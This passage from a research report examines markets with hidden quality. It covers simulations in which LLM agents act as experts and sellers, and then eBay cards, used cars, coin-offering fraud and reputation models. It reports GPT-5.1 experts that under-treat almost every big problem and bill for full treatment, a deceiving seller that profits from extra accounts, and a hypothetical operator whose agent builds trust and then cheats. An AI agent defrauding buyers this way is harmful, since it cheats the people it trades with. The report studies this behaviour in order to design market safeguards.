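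Agent Bazaar's other scenario, in which firms undercut one another into bankruptcy, involves no hidden quality.

### A market for repairs nobody can check

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies a market for credence goods with four experts and four customers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It could be a market for car repairs or medical treatment, but the instructions refer only to "Player A" and "Player B".

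Each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, but doesn't know which it is. Solving it is worth 10. A full treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem. A basic treatment costs 2 and solves only a small one. Experts post a price for each treatment, in whole numbers from 1 to 11, and customers either choose an expert or stay at home, which gives them 1.6. An expert with no customers earns nothing.

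Experts always diagnose the problem correctly and can use this knowledge to cheat in three ways. They can give a basic treatment for a big problem (under-treatment), give a full treatment for a small one (over-treatment), or give the basic treatment and bill for the full one (overcharging). Erlei and Meub compared three sets of rules:

- With no institution, experts may do all of these.
- With verifiability, customers can see which treatment they received, so experts can't overcharge.
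- With liability, experts must solve the problem, so they can't under-treat.

Standard theory gives a definite prediction for each. With no institution, an expert who cares only about money gives everyone the basic treatment and bills the higher price, *P*. Customers expect this. The treatment works half the time, so a visit is worth 0.5 × 10 − *P*, or 5 − *P*, to them. They come only if that is at least 1.6, so *P* can be at most 3.4, or 3 in whole numbers. A price of 2 would only cover the cost of the treatment, so competition drives the price to 3, where a customer gains 2 on average and the expert earns 1 per customer.

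In this prediction, all four customers still buy, but everyone with a big problem is under-treated. Total income is 12 per round, compared with 24 if every expert were honest, because a solved problem is worth 10 and the right treatment costs 4 on average. If nobody traded, the four customers would collect a total of 6.4. The predicted outcome resembles the two-quality market after the good items have gone, because buyers expect the worst and pay accordingly.

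Verifiability should fix this, because customers can compare the experts' margins. An expert who charges 3 for the basic treatment and 7 for the full one makes 1 on either and has no reason to choose the wrong one. An expert with unequal margins will favour the more profitable treatment, and customers who understand this will go elsewhere. Under liability, experts should charge a flat 5 and solve every problem. They would bill the higher price even for basic treatments, but that only moves money from customer to expert. Each rule should raise total income to 24.

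### What happened in a single round

Erlei and Meub ran 50 one-round markets for each combination of rule and instruction. They gave some experts no goal and told others to maximise their own earnings, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximise the two sides' combined earnings. The table gives the average prices for the basic and full treatments and whether customers came.

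| Experts' goal | No institution | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 5 and 8, nobody came | 4 and 7, all came | 8 and 8, all came |
| Own earnings | 5 and 7, nobody came | 5 and 9, nobody came | 8 and 8, all came |
| Fairness | 4 and 8, nobody came | 6 and 8, nobody came | 6 and 8, all came |
| Combined earnings | 2 and 6, almost all came | 2 and 3, all came | 2 and 6, all came |

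Without an institution, trade collapsed completely in three of the four cases. Customers were right not to buy from the first two groups of experts, who planned to give everyone the basic treatment and charge the full price. At a price of 7 or 8, a customer would have lost 2 or 3 on average. Theory predicted the fraud but not the collapse, which happened because the experts asked more than twice what a wary customer should pay.

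The fairness case comes closer to a lemons problem. The experts were almost entirely honest, and a customer who visited one could expect to gain about 4, compared with 1.6 for staying at home. But nobody came, because the customers couldn't know that the experts were honest, and both sides missed out on a worthwhile trade. Still, all four experts in each market had the same instructions, so no bad seller was driving out a good one.

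Under verifiability, experts maximising their own earnings charged 5 and 9. These prices give equal margins of 3, which should signal honesty, but no customers came. Experts without a goal charged 4 and 7, which makes the basic treatment more profitable, and they attracted every customer. Those customers could expect to gain only 1, less than if they had stayed out of the market. Customers seem to have reacted to the price levels and ignored what the margins implied. Trusting the equal margins would also have been a mistake, because the experts who set them still planned widespread under-treatment, although it earned them nothing extra.

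Liability brought every customer back, whatever the experts' goal, but customers gained little. At a price of 8, they kept 2, barely more than if they had stayed out of the market, while experts made about 4 per customer. The simulation enforced the rule perfectly because the software removed the option of under-treating. Nobody had to notice under-treatment, prove it or collect from an expert who had disappeared, the steps at which liability for credence goods usually fails.

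### Sixteen rounds of cheating

Most markets last longer than one round, so Erlei and Meub also ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each combination, leaving out liability. Each agent could see its own past prices, choices and earnings.

When experts maximised their own earnings and there was no institution, almost no customers came in the first round, but almost all came from the fourth round onwards. The experts had cut their prices, and the higher price settled between 4 and 6. They hadn't become more honest, and they under-treated every big problem that customers brought them. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes it as a recurring finding that language-model traders behave worse once honesty is no longer profitable, and 16 rounds with the same customers didn't change this.

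Without an institution, customers paid between 3.9 and 4.7 on average in the markets where experts had no goal or a selfish one. A customer who always gets the basic treatment should pay no more than 3.4, so these customers would have done better by staying out of the market, at least with an even mix of problems. These markets harmed buyers without collapsing, and the harm may be hard for a buyer to notice. Someone paying 4 gains 6 when the treatment works and loses 4 when it doesn't, so a few lucky rounds would make the market look attractive.

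With verifiability, nearly all customers entered the market, and the average price was below 3. At that price, customers did slightly better than if they had stayed out, even though nearly every big problem went untreated. Only the low-quality service sold, at a price that matched its quality, and about half of the possible value was lost. This is close to the end state of a lemons market, but it happened because every expert chose to supply the worse service, not because better experts left.

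### Did reputation help?

In half of the 16-round markets, customers could recognise experts from earlier rounds. This reputation was private, so each customer knew only about their own dealings with an expert. Erlei and Meub report that reputation raised total income from 14.6 to 20.2 per round among experts with no goal and no institution, but reduced it from 15.2 to 9.8 among those maximising their own earnings.

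Those totals are suspiciously high or low. Prices don't affect total income, because they only move money between experts and customers. If every expert gives the basic treatment, each sale adds 8 when the problem is small and loses 2 when it is big. With four customers and an even mix of problems, total income can't average more than 12. Total incomes of 15.2 and 9.8 would require about 69% of treated customers to have had small problems in the first case and 47% in the second. Each condition had more than 600 sales, so independent draws would almost never produce a share as high as 69%. Much of the reported difference therefore comes from which problems the customers happened to have.

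To correct this, the table keeps the published rates of trade and mistreatment but assumes an even mix of problems. It covers the agents and the human experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), on which Erlei and Meub based their market. All figures are total income per round, and the human column leaves out the 1.6 that sellers received when they had no customers.

| Condition | No goal, reported | No goal, even mix | Own earnings, reported | Own earnings, even mix | Humans, even mix |
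|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | 14.6 | 10.7 | 15.2 | 10.1 | 12.4 |
| With private reputation | 20.2 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 10.8 | 14.2 |
| Verifiability | 8.0 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 11.7 | 15.4 |
| Verifiability and reputation | 15.2 | 12.0 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 17.3 |

After the correction, neither safeguard had much effect on the agent markets, for better or worse. Total income stayed between 10 and 13, around the 12 that theory predicts for a market full of fraud. The remaining benefit came mostly from customers buying more often. Reputation made experts with no goal slightly more honest, and their under-treatment of big problems fell from nearly 100% to 87% when there was no institution. It made no difference to experts maximising their own earnings.

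Customers kept choosing mainly on price, which gave experts little reason to improve. Private reputation is also a weaker remedy than a public record, because an expert who cheats one customer risks losing only that customer, whereas a public record would warn the other three too.

### How people did in the same market

Human experts also cheated often in this market, but less when there were safeguards. They under-treated 73% of big problems with no institution or reputation, 53% with verifiability, and 36% with both verifiability and reputation. The safeguards made little difference to GPT-5.1 agents with no goal, which under-treated more than 99% of big problems in all three conditions.

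Erlei and Meub conclude that agent markets are often more efficient than human ones, but human markets score higher in all four conditions when the mix of problems is even and payments to idle sellers are removed. With no institution or reputation, the paper reports efficiency scores of 47% for agents without a goal and 13% for people. The agents in that comparison happened to get a favorable mix of problems. People were also measured against a higher baseline, because idle human sellers received 1.6 and idle agents received nothing.

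Other differences don't depend on the mix. An expert who attracted any customers attracted about three of the four in the agent markets, compared with about one and a half in the human ones. Although the agents were much easier to cheat on quality, they usually paid lower prices than people did. With no institution, people paid 5.35 on average and agents without a goal paid 4.66. Under verifiability, the averages were 5.19 and 2.70.

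### Honest experts who lose money

The experts' instructions mattered far more than either safeguard. Over 16 rounds, experts told to care about fairness under-treated less than 5% of big problems in every condition. They over-treated about a quarter to two fifths of small ones, which wastes money but still solves the customer's problem. Experts told to maximise combined earnings were also mostly honest. Total income under both instructions was between about 19.6 and 23.5, close to the maximum of 24.

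Much of this honesty benefited customers at the experts' expense. Without an institution, experts maximising combined earnings lost about 0.8 to 1.1 per round. Fairness-minded experts roughly broke even without reputation and made 0.9 with it. A firm would not keep running an agent that loses money on honest work, so these markets could not last without a subsidy or higher prices.

Verifiability looks more promising here. Under that rule, fairness-minded experts earned 0.85 per round without reputation and 1.15 with it, compared with 0.54 and 0.85 for experts maximising their own earnings. Erlei and Meub suggest that the rule could reward sellers for taking customers' interests into account.

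Fairness-minded and selfish experts never competed in the same market. Customers paid the fairness-minded experts about 5.8 on average and the selfish ones about 2.7 to 2.9. Customers in these experiments mostly chose low prices, so the selfish experts would probably have taken most of the business if they had competed directly. Mixing the two kinds would have been a fairly direct test of whether bad sellers drive out good ones, and would have required only a change to the instructions.

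### What the designs leave out

A simulation can test unravelling only if good sellers can refuse the going price and buyers can keep revising that price as average quality falls, as in the theoretical model of *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026).

Agent Bazaar fixes the number of honest sellers for each run. In Erlei and Meub's market, experts must post prices and earn nothing if they attract nobody, so they have no better option than to compete. Dulleck and colleagues, by contrast, gave human sellers 1.6 for sitting out. Wang and colleagues' sellers can choose to do nothing and have a minimum price they will accept, so honest ones could in principle withdraw. But the main results track the 20 agents under test, and seven days may be too short for the other 80 to stop trusting the market.

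Two other simulations come close in other respects. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, produced and bartered three goods. Each agent needed the two goods it couldn't make, and a trading partner could take its goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen added four defectors that always cheated after 50 rounds, four more after 100 and eight more after 150, bringing them to 47% of the market. Unlike in Agent Bazaar, the defectors joined the honest traders instead of replacing them.

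When the agents' only protection was conversation and their own memories, honest traders' average gains fell 11%, from 318 in the first 50 rounds to 283 in the last 50. The market shrank slightly but survived. Honest traders remembered every partner's record, so they could keep dealing with reliable partners and easily ignore newcomers who cheated. The danger in this market was also moral hazard, because all honest agents made goods of the same quality. The market therefore had no better sellers to lose, and agents gained nothing if they stopped trading.

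Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a freelance market in which everyone can see a worker's past ratings but nobody can see its skill directly. In each of 100 rounds, a worker agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve at one kind of task. Workers trained less when they could see the previous round's winning prices, because they undercut one another, and trained more when pay depended on the quality of their work. A market could lose quality in this way without any seller leaving. The simulation does not test unravelling either, because a fixed formula stood in for the buyers and the workers could not quit.

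| Simulation | What sellers can hide | Who sets prices | Can good sellers leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Bazaar | the grade of the car | sellers | no |
| Erlei and Meub | which treatment the customer needs | sellers | no |
| Wang and colleagues | condition, and whether they have the item | buyers and sellers, by haggling | yes, but the results don't follow it |
| Ng and Shen | whether they will deliver | both sides, by barter | they can stop trading, but gain nothing |
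| Chiu and colleagues | their skill | workers, by bidding | no |

How a simulation sets prices matters as much as whether it lets traders leave. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), for example, the platform sets the price for each level of quality, so suspicious buyers can't offer less.

These simulations also fix the number of deceivers or add them on a schedule, instead of letting more enter while deception is profitable. Agent Bazaar's figures suggest that opening more accounts would have been profitable. The deceiver took less than 5% of revenue with three accounts and at least 10% with nine, and the total it took in probably rose even though buyers bid less.

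### Few runs and one model

Agent Bazaar has three runs for each combination of settings, and Ng and Shen have one. These small numbers matter because results often differ between runs with identical settings. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a simulation of agents hiring freight carriers, such runs varied widely in how much business went to a few carriers. Ng and Shen later replaced their simple defectors with saboteurs run by a language model, in a market where a neutral mediator could carry out trades. In the first such run, honest traders did 14% better than they had against the simple defectors. Ng and Shen suggest that the saboteurs accidentally made the market more active, but with only one run of each kind, chance is just as plausible.

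Using one model for every agent in a role causes a different problem, because copies of a model tend to have the same preferences. All the sellers in Agent Bazaar's experiments ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and every agent in Erlei and Meub's market ran on GPT-5.1. In the freight simulation, shippers with identical preferences crowded onto a single carrier on the first day, before any carrier had a track record. Something similar probably explains why three of Erlei and Meub's four customers so often chose the same expert. Buying agents that ran on many different models would spread their business more widely, and a trick that worked on one wouldn't necessarily work on the others. Chiu and colleagues put eight models in the same market, and they behaved quite differently. One won 93% of its bids by charging little more than half the posted budget, while another spent 13% of its rounds training.

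*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* found that language-model traders approach the competitive price less reliably than people do, even in a simple auction without hidden quality. Poor bargaining may therefore explain some of the lost trade in lemons simulations. Erlei and Meub's liability markets provide a partial control for this, since they show that GPT-5.1 customers will buy when they can count on their problem being solved.

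### When careful agents go bankrupt

None of the 2026 experiments found for this report combines hidden quality, freely set prices and honest sellers who can leave. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to real exit, since agents that lose money disappear.

Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer arithmetic questions such as 60,494 × 65,125 − 15,306 × 43,936. They differ only in their system prompts, the instructions that tell a model how to behave. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and receives 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, a wrong answer costs 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent pays 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. When an agent's balance falls below zero, a new agent takes its place, with a prompt reworded from that of one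 of the five most profitable agents. The agents don't know the payment rules and have no memory, so they can't plan to cheat.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times for 25 rounds. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when wrong answers were expensive, but fell to 10% when only tokens were expensive. Agents that wrote out their working were right more often but used more tokens. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per question, the average at the start, lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. The surviving prompts were instructions to answer without any reasoning, and in eight of the ten runs all the remaining agents descended from a single original agent.

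A third version removed agents at random, to check whether rewording the prompts changed behaviour by itself. Accuracy in that version rose from 38% to 67%, although ten runs were too few to rule out chance. Because accuracy did not fall when agents were removed at random, the fall to 10% came from selection.

This is the supply side of a lemons market. Careful and careless sellers receive the same payment, but careful sellers have higher costs, so they disappear. No agent intended to deceive anyone, so a market could lose its good sellers even if every model in it were honest. The simulation lacks the demand side because it has no buyers, and the payment stays at 100 however bad the answers become. If buyers had reduced the payment in line with accuracy, it would have fallen to about 27, and even most of the careless agents would have gone bankrupt.

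A fuller test could use the two-quality market. Each selling agent would hold an item worth either 800 or 100 to it, set its own price and be free to keep the item. Buying agents would see the results of past sales, and the researchers would raise the share of bad items from below one quarter to above it. A second set of runs would make quality visible. The selling agents would also need a reason to keep a good item rather than sell it cheaply. Erlei and Meub's experts kept serving customers at a loss when instructed to maximise combined earnings, and sellers like that would stay in the market however low the price fell.

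## What human online markets did when buyers could not inspect the goods

In online markets between people, unlike in the simulations, honest sellers can leave and deceivers can keep entering as long as deception is profitable. In the early years of the auction site eBay, buyers committed to goods they had never seen, from strangers who might live several states away. eBay still had more than a hundred million registered members by November 2005, although Akerlof's argument suggests that such a market should struggle.

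### The early record of auction fraud

Fraud grew quickly along with the auctions. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2000) received 107 complaints about internet auctions in 1997 and 10,700 in 1999. It logged more than 51,000 in 2002. The total for 2004 was above 98,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internet Auction Complaints Increase*.

The Internet Fraud Complaint Center, which the FBI ran with a partner organisation, saw a similar rise. The *IFCC 2001 Internet Fraud Report* (2002) reports 16,775 fraud complaints that the center passed to the authorities, with losses of $17.8 million. The *IFCC 2002 Internet Fraud Report* (2003) reports 48,252 complaints and losses of $54 million. These totals cover every kind of internet fraud. Auctions were the largest category, with nearly 43% of complaints in 2001 (roughly 7,200) and 46% in 2002 (roughly 22,200).

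None of these counts measures how risky an auction was, because trade was also growing and more victims were learning where to complain. Many victims presumably never complained. A buyer who paid for a near-perfect collectible and received a mediocre one might not have known they had been cheated.

### One hundred baseball cards

Jin and Kato (2006), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, measured quality directly by buying baseball cards on eBay and having experts examine them. A card's value depends on tiny flaws that a scanned picture rarely shows. For $6 to $20, independent firms will grade a card's condition from 1 to 10 and seal the card in plastic with a serial number.

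In May 2001, a 1989 Ken Griffey Jr. card with a certified grade of 10 sold on eBay for an average of $1,450. Ungraded copies that sellers claimed were 10s sold for about $94. A seller who believed that claim would have paid to have the card graded.

Many buyers believed sellers' unverified claims about quality. Jin and Kato tracked 1,124 auctions of five popular cards between April and December 2001. Of the 372 ungraded cards, 148 came with a claim of 9 or better. Compared with cards whose sellers claimed less than a 9, a claim of 9 raised the price by about 40% and a claim of 10 raised it by about 67% (log differences of 0.33 and 0.51).

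Over the following winter, Jin and Kato bought ungraded copies of the same five cards. Each week they bid on copies with the boldest claims and copies with mid-range claims, but only in auctions that already had another bidder. The table covers 100 purchases and excludes seven cards that arrived late.

| | Boldest claims | Middling claims |
|---|---|---|
| Cards paid for | 53 | 47 |
| Never delivered | 3 | 1 |
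| Counterfeit | 6 | 1 |
| Average grade claimed | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Average grade of genuine cards | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Average price paid | $73 | $48 |
| Average value received | $35 | $37 |

Sellers had claimed a grade of 9 or better for 66 of the 100 cards. Only one of the 100 was graded 9, and none scored higher, so at most one of those 66 cards matched its listing. Sellers who made the highest claims delivered no better cards than other sellers and committed outright fraud about four times as often.

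Jin and Kato bid high to be sure of winning, which inflated the prices they paid. But ordinary buyers were overpaying too. In the auctions Jin and Kato had watched, ungraded cards sold for about 6% more than a standard price guide's low price for a grade 8 card. The genuine cards in the experiment averaged grade 7.3, and a grade 7 card was worth about half as much as a grade 8.

On eBay, 81% of auctions for ungraded cards ended in a sale, the same share as for graded cards. In Akerlof's model, buyers would have cut their offers until the price matched the quality. Jin and Kato think the most likely reason they didn't is that some buyers underestimated the risk. The winners of ungraded cards with a claimed grade of 10 had an average eBay rating of 81, compared with 222 for buyers of graded cards, which suggests they were newer to the site. As buyers learned, they moved to graded cards and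 newcomers took their place.

The best cards had also moved to the graded market. Two thirds of the auctions were for graded cards, and 88% of those had a grade of 8 or more. Akerlof's prediction therefore held in part, since good cards largely disappeared from the ungraded market. Their owners could sell them graded instead, so buyers didn't have to trust the seller's description.

eBay's published fraud rate, usually below 0.1%, counted only cases that buyers reported to its protection programme, so it would have missed most bad card sales. Jin and Kato estimated that buyers received a fake or nothing in about 3% of all online card sales. Neither figure includes genuine cards in worse condition than the seller claimed.

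One eBay seller completed seven honest sales to earn good ratings, then waited more than three weeks, until eBay had deleted the details of what he had sold. He then ran 27 auctions within a week, took buyers' money and sent nothing in 25 of them, and abandoned the account.

### Cars that buyers could check

Used cars, Akerlof's own example, sold surprisingly well on the same site. People bought about 36,000 vehicles a month through eBay Motors, three quarters of them from a seller in another state. Lewis (2011) argues in *Asymmetric Information, Adverse Selection and Online Disclosure* that the listing itself protected buyers, because a seller who posted photographs and a description entered into a fairly precise contract to deliver the car shown.

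Disclosure takes effort, and in a 2009 version of the paper Lewis uses an example with three equally common kinds of car to show how this affects which ones sell. A good car is worth $2,500 to buyers and $2,000 to its owner, a middling one $1,800 and $1,500, and a lemon $1,100 and $1,000. If sellers can't prove quality, only lemons sell. If proof is free, every car sells. If proof costs $400, the owner of a good car can pay for it and still gain $100, but the owner of a middling car would lose $100 and so keeps the car. Owners of middling cars sell only if proof costs less than $300.

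Lewis analysed about 82,500 car listings. A tenth photograph was associated with a price about 1.75% higher, or $190 on the average car. Cars whose descriptions mentioned receipts sold for 13.4% more, while those described as having something broken sold for 13.7% less. Part of the photograph effect arises because owners of better cars have more to show. To separate the effect of the photographs from that of the car's quality, Lewis looked at dealers who had switched to software that made listings easier to produce. After switching, they posted about ten more photographs per car and their prices rose, although the estimated effect of each photograph was smaller.

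These prices show that buyers believed the listings, but the listings could still have been false. Card buyers also paid more for bold claims, and those claims were nearly worthless as evidence of quality. Lewis had no independent measure of the cars' condition, so his price data alone can't rule out that car buyers also paid more for unreliable claims.

The better reason to think car sellers were more honest is that most buyers collected the car in person and could compare it with the listing before paying. If the seller shipped the car, an intermediary often held the payment until the buyer had inspected it. eBay kept the listing for at least 20 days, and seriously misdescribing a car was fraud. A card buyer, by contrast, paid first and could not prove that the seller had sent a different copy from the one pictured. Lewis also checked the title records of 100 Honda Accords sold on eBay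 and found that 85 had changed hands within a couple of months.

Professional traders also seem to have chosen where to trade a car based on whether they needed to see it. Overby and Mitra (2014) found that wholesale buyers and sellers used an electronic market for vehicles with little risk of hidden faults and relied on physical markets for general trade.

### The coin offerings of 2017 and 2018

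Initial coin offerings gave buyers far weaker protection. In a coin offering, a start-up sells digital tokens to the public, usually to pay for a product it has not yet built. Buyers have little information except a website and a "white paper", a description of the project that typically nobody has checked. Once the start-up has their money, nobody audits its spending. Buyers therefore face both adverse selection, because some issuers never intend to build anything, and moral hazard, because others may stop trying.

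The market for initial coin offerings "grew explosively in 2017 and early 2018", according to Howell, Niessner and Yermack. In *Initial Coin Offerings, Information Disclosure, and Fraud*, later published in a peer-reviewed journal, Hornuf, Kück and Schwienbacher (2020) searched for reports of fraud in 1,393 offerings between September 2016 and July 2018. They found suspected or confirmed fraud in 274 offerings (about one in five) and confirmed fraud in 175 (about one in eight). Some of these were attacks by outsiders who tricked buyers into sending money to the wrong place, so the share of dishonest issuers was lower than the share of offerings with fraud.

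Undetected fraud has the opposite effect. In *Trust, but verify*, Phua, Sang and colleagues used a statistical method that tries to allow for unreported scams, and estimated that 40% of 5,935 offerings were scams, costing buyers $12 billion. In a later version, *The economics of financial scams* (2023), the estimated share rose to almost half, while estimated losses fell to just over $6 billion. These estimates changed so much between versions that they are only a rough guide.

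Many issuers that weren't scams soon went quiet. Fortune (2018) reported that finance researchers Hugo Benedetti and Leonard Kostovetsky used start-ups' Twitter accounts to judge whether they were active, and found that only 44.2% still were 120 days after their offering ended.

Hornuf and colleagues found that what issuers disclosed barely predicted which offerings would turn out to be fraudulent. The people behind one scam, Benebit, had tweeted for more than a year, spent about $500,000 on marketing and earned high marks from review sites. They raised $2.7 million and vanished after someone noticed that their staff photographs came from a British school's website. The marketing cost less than a fifth of what the fraud brought in, so heavy spending on it was not a reliable sign of a serious company.

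Buyers kept coming partly because they could resell the tokens. *Digital tulips* (Benedetti and Kostovetsky, 2021) reports an average return of 179% between the offering and the first day of trading, over an average of 16 days. Buyers who expected to resell in about two weeks had little reason to ask whether the product would ever exist.

The market for coin offerings grew very fast while a large share of what it sold was worthless. The boom ended in 2018, but it isn't a clean example of unravelling because outside events helped to shrink the market. Cryptocurrency prices crashed that year, regulators had begun to sue issuers, and China and South Korea banned the offerings outright. Any of these could explain much of the decline. The money also didn't stop completely. Phua and colleagues cite an estimate that coin offerings had raised $50 billion in total through 2020.

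### Why some markets kept their good sellers

Fraud alone did not stop trade in any of these markets. They differed most clearly in whether good sellers could prove the quality of their goods. Owners of fine baseball cards could have them graded, and car sellers could post detailed listings that buyers would check against the car when they collected it. Sellers of ungraded cards and new tokens could only make claims, which deceivers easily copied. Trade in those two markets stayed active because enough buyers overestimated what they were getting or expected to resell to somebody who did.

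The comparison between graded and ungraded cards is the strongest evidence for this, because the site, the cards and the period were the same. The comparison between cars and tokens is much weaker evidence, because almost everything else about them differed too. Researchers also tend to study markets that became large. A site that lost its good sellers in its first few months would have left few records, so these cases probably make online markets look more resilient than they are.

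eBay's growth also tells us little about markets without safeguards. At the time of the card experiment, it already had public ratings and a limited refund scheme. By 2005, it had added optional identity checks, a programme to remove high-risk sellers and higher payment insurance, and it was steering buyers towards reputable certifiers.

### What carries over to agents

As in human online markets, buyers and sellers in agent marketplaces would be far from each other. An official said in the FBI's *New Report Shows What Internet Scams Cost Americans Most* (2002) that fraud is hard to investigate when offender and victim are thousands of miles apart. The problem could be worse for agents, because nobody can collect a dataset or a piece of research in person. The closest equivalent is a test run before payment, which works for software but less well for a report whose value is gone once the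 buyer has read it.

Anonymity and cheap listings also carry over. An eBay seller in 2001 needed only a working email address or a credit card number to open an account, and could hold several accounts with no visible link between them. Sites that advertised coin offerings typically listed them for free. Listing a car cost $40, a small fraction of the average price of about $11,000.

Agents could improve on human markets by lowering the cost of proving quality. In Lewis's example, middling cars return to the market once disclosure costs less than $300, and an agent could document most goods for far less than that. But it could fabricate the documents just as cheaply. Photographs of cars were informative because the buyer would later see the car, so cheaper disclosure helps only if someone still checks the documents against the goods.

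### Effort, learning and names

People had to work to commit fraud. The card seller with the seven honest sales spent weeks preparing for one week of cheating, and the people behind Benebit spent more than a year. AI agents would remove most of that work, and waiting a long time takes them almost no effort.

Effort also limited whom human deceivers could target. Phua and colleagues found that for 34% of tokens, details such as the issuer's fundraising target differed between listing sites. They also found that offerings with at least one such discrepancy had more than three times the odds of being scams, and suggest that scammers left the discrepancies in deliberately so that careful investors would notice them and leave without taking up the scammers' time with questions. A selling agent can answer a thousand sceptical questions for very little money, so its operator has less reason to put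 careful buyers off. Buying agents could easily compare listings across sites, but scammers who use selling agents may leave fewer discrepancies for them to find.

The market for ungraded cards survived because buyers learned slowly and overpaid in the meantime. Each newcomer had to discover separately that a seller's claim of a grade 10 meant nothing. Nearly all buying agents could learn this in a day if they share records, or if a developer corrects a mistake in a model that millions of people use. That would protect the people they buy for, but it would also remove the overpayment that let trade continue. Sellers of good products who can't prove their quality could lose their customers almost at once, whereas card sellers had years to start using graders. Agents that keep no memory between purchases might instead go on overpaying indefinitely.

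Most people who sold on eBay probably also had a real name and address that someone could trace. The Internet Fraud Complaint Center knew enough about the alleged fraudsters in 2001 to report that half of them lived in five US states. In May of that year, an operation based on its complaints led to charges against about 90 people, whose schemes had more than 56,000 victims. The risk of prosecution may have kept many other sellers honest, although Jin and Kato could not separate its effect from that of conscience or the wish to protect a good rating.

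An AI agent has no conscience to stop it from cheating when its operator tells it to, and it can't go to prison, so any deterrent has to work on the operator. But enforcement can recover little of what buyers lose. By January 2021, the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action against 68 cryptocurrency offerings and won judgments of $99.8 million, less than 2% of even the lower estimate of buyers' losses.

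## Ratings and complaints

Because enforcement recovers so little, online markets have relied heavily on ratings to keep sellers honest. A reputation system publishes past buyers' opinions of a seller, so a cheated buyer can warn later ones. A seller who cheats then loses the profit on sales to those later buyers. Honesty is more profitable when that loss exceeds the gain from cheating now.

### When honesty pays

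Suppose an honest sale earns the seller *h*, a dishonest one earns *g*, and a single bad rating ends the seller's business. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of a dollar earned on the next sale. It is below 1 because the seller would rather have the money now and because there may be no next sale. A seller who is always honest earns *h* + δ*h* + δ²*h* and so on, which adds up to *h*/(1 − δ). A seller who cheats now earns *g* and nothing afterwards. Honesty therefore pays if

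*h*/(1 − δ) ≥ *g*, or equivalently δ ≥ 1 − *h*/*g*

In the two-quality market, when a fifth of the items are bad and the price is 840, a good item earns its seller 40 and a bad one earns 740. The discount factor must then be at least 0.946, so the seller must expect to make about 18.5 sales. An agent might make that many in an afternoon, so impatience hardly matters, and the discount factor depends mainly on how likely the account is to keep trading.

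The condition becomes much harder to meet if few cheated buyers leave bad ratings. If only one in ten does, δ must be at least 0.994, which corresponds to a horizon of about 176 sales. Slow ratings have a similar effect. A selling agent that can complete 100 dishonest sales before the first bad rating appears earns 74,000 from them, as much as it would earn from 1,850 honest sales.

Ratings reduce *n*, the number of sales a deceptive seller can make under one identity. They can do this faster than a platform that requires proof, because buyers who can't prove deception can still complain publicly. In the earlier example, the seller made ten sales under one identity and earned 6,350. If half of cheated buyers leave a bad rating and the first one ends sales under that identity, *n* falls to two and earnings fall to 1,230. An honest seller would need about 31 sales to earn that much, so cheating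 still pays for anyone who can buy a new identity for 50.

### The last sale

A seller who knows a sale is their last has no future profit to protect. In *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, Tadelis gives an example in which a buyer pays $15 in advance for an item they value at $25, and shipping costs the seller $5. An honest seller earns $10, while one who sends nothing earns $15. Some sellers are always honest and the rest care only about profit. If there is only one sale, the profit-seekers cheat, so buyers should buy only if at least 60% of sellers are honest.

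Now suppose the seller can make a second sale a month later, to a buyer who knows how the first one went. A profit-seeker who cheats at once earns $15. One who waits until the second month to cheat earns $10 + $15δ, which is at least as much if the discount factor δ is one third or more. Buyers can also be less suspicious, because they can refuse to buy from a seller who has cheated. If they are patient, they should take the risk in the first month as long as at least three sellers in seven are honest.

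The profit-seeker still cheats in the second month, and adding more months only postpones the fraud. If buyers knew that every seller was a profit-seeker, they would refuse the last sale. With no last sale to lose, the seller would cheat in the sale before it, so buyers would refuse that one too, and so on back to the first. Sellers who are honest regardless of incentives prevent this, because profit-seekers then gain by passing for honest sellers. AI models that deal honestly by default could have the same effect in an agent marketplace.

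Sellers often know when they plan to stop trading, but buyers rarely do. An operator could have its agent deal honestly for months, choose a date to quit, and then cheat as many buyers as possible in the final hour.

### What a record was worth on eBay

To measure the value of a good rating, researchers need to separate it from everything else good sellers do well. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, did this with an established postcard dealer who had more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. He prepared 200 matched pairs of postcard lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other through one of seven new accounts. He wrote the listings and packed the cards for both, so buyers got the same service.

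Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established account. It also sold 63% of its lots, compared with 56% for the new accounts. The premium estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about −1% to 19%, and most of the lots were cheap.

A premium of that size could make honesty much more attractive. In the two-quality market, it would raise the price from 840 to 908 and the profit on a good item from 40 to 108. The profit on a bad item would rise only from 740 to 808, so a seller would need to expect about 7.5 sales, instead of 18.5, for honesty to be worthwhile.

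In a second trial, Resnick and colleagues gave some of the new accounts one or two complaints that an item was not as described, and found no effect on what buyers would pay. The trial had only 35 pairs and could have missed a moderate effect. Also, the listing page at the time showed only a net score, so buyers had to click through to see the complaints.

Bad ratings seem to reduce a seller's sales. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found that weekly sales growth fell from 5% before the first negative rating to −8% after it. If those rates lasted ten weeks, a seller who started with 100 sales a week would end with about 43 instead of 163. The rating may not have caused all of the drop, since a seller whose service is getting worse would probably lose customers anyway.

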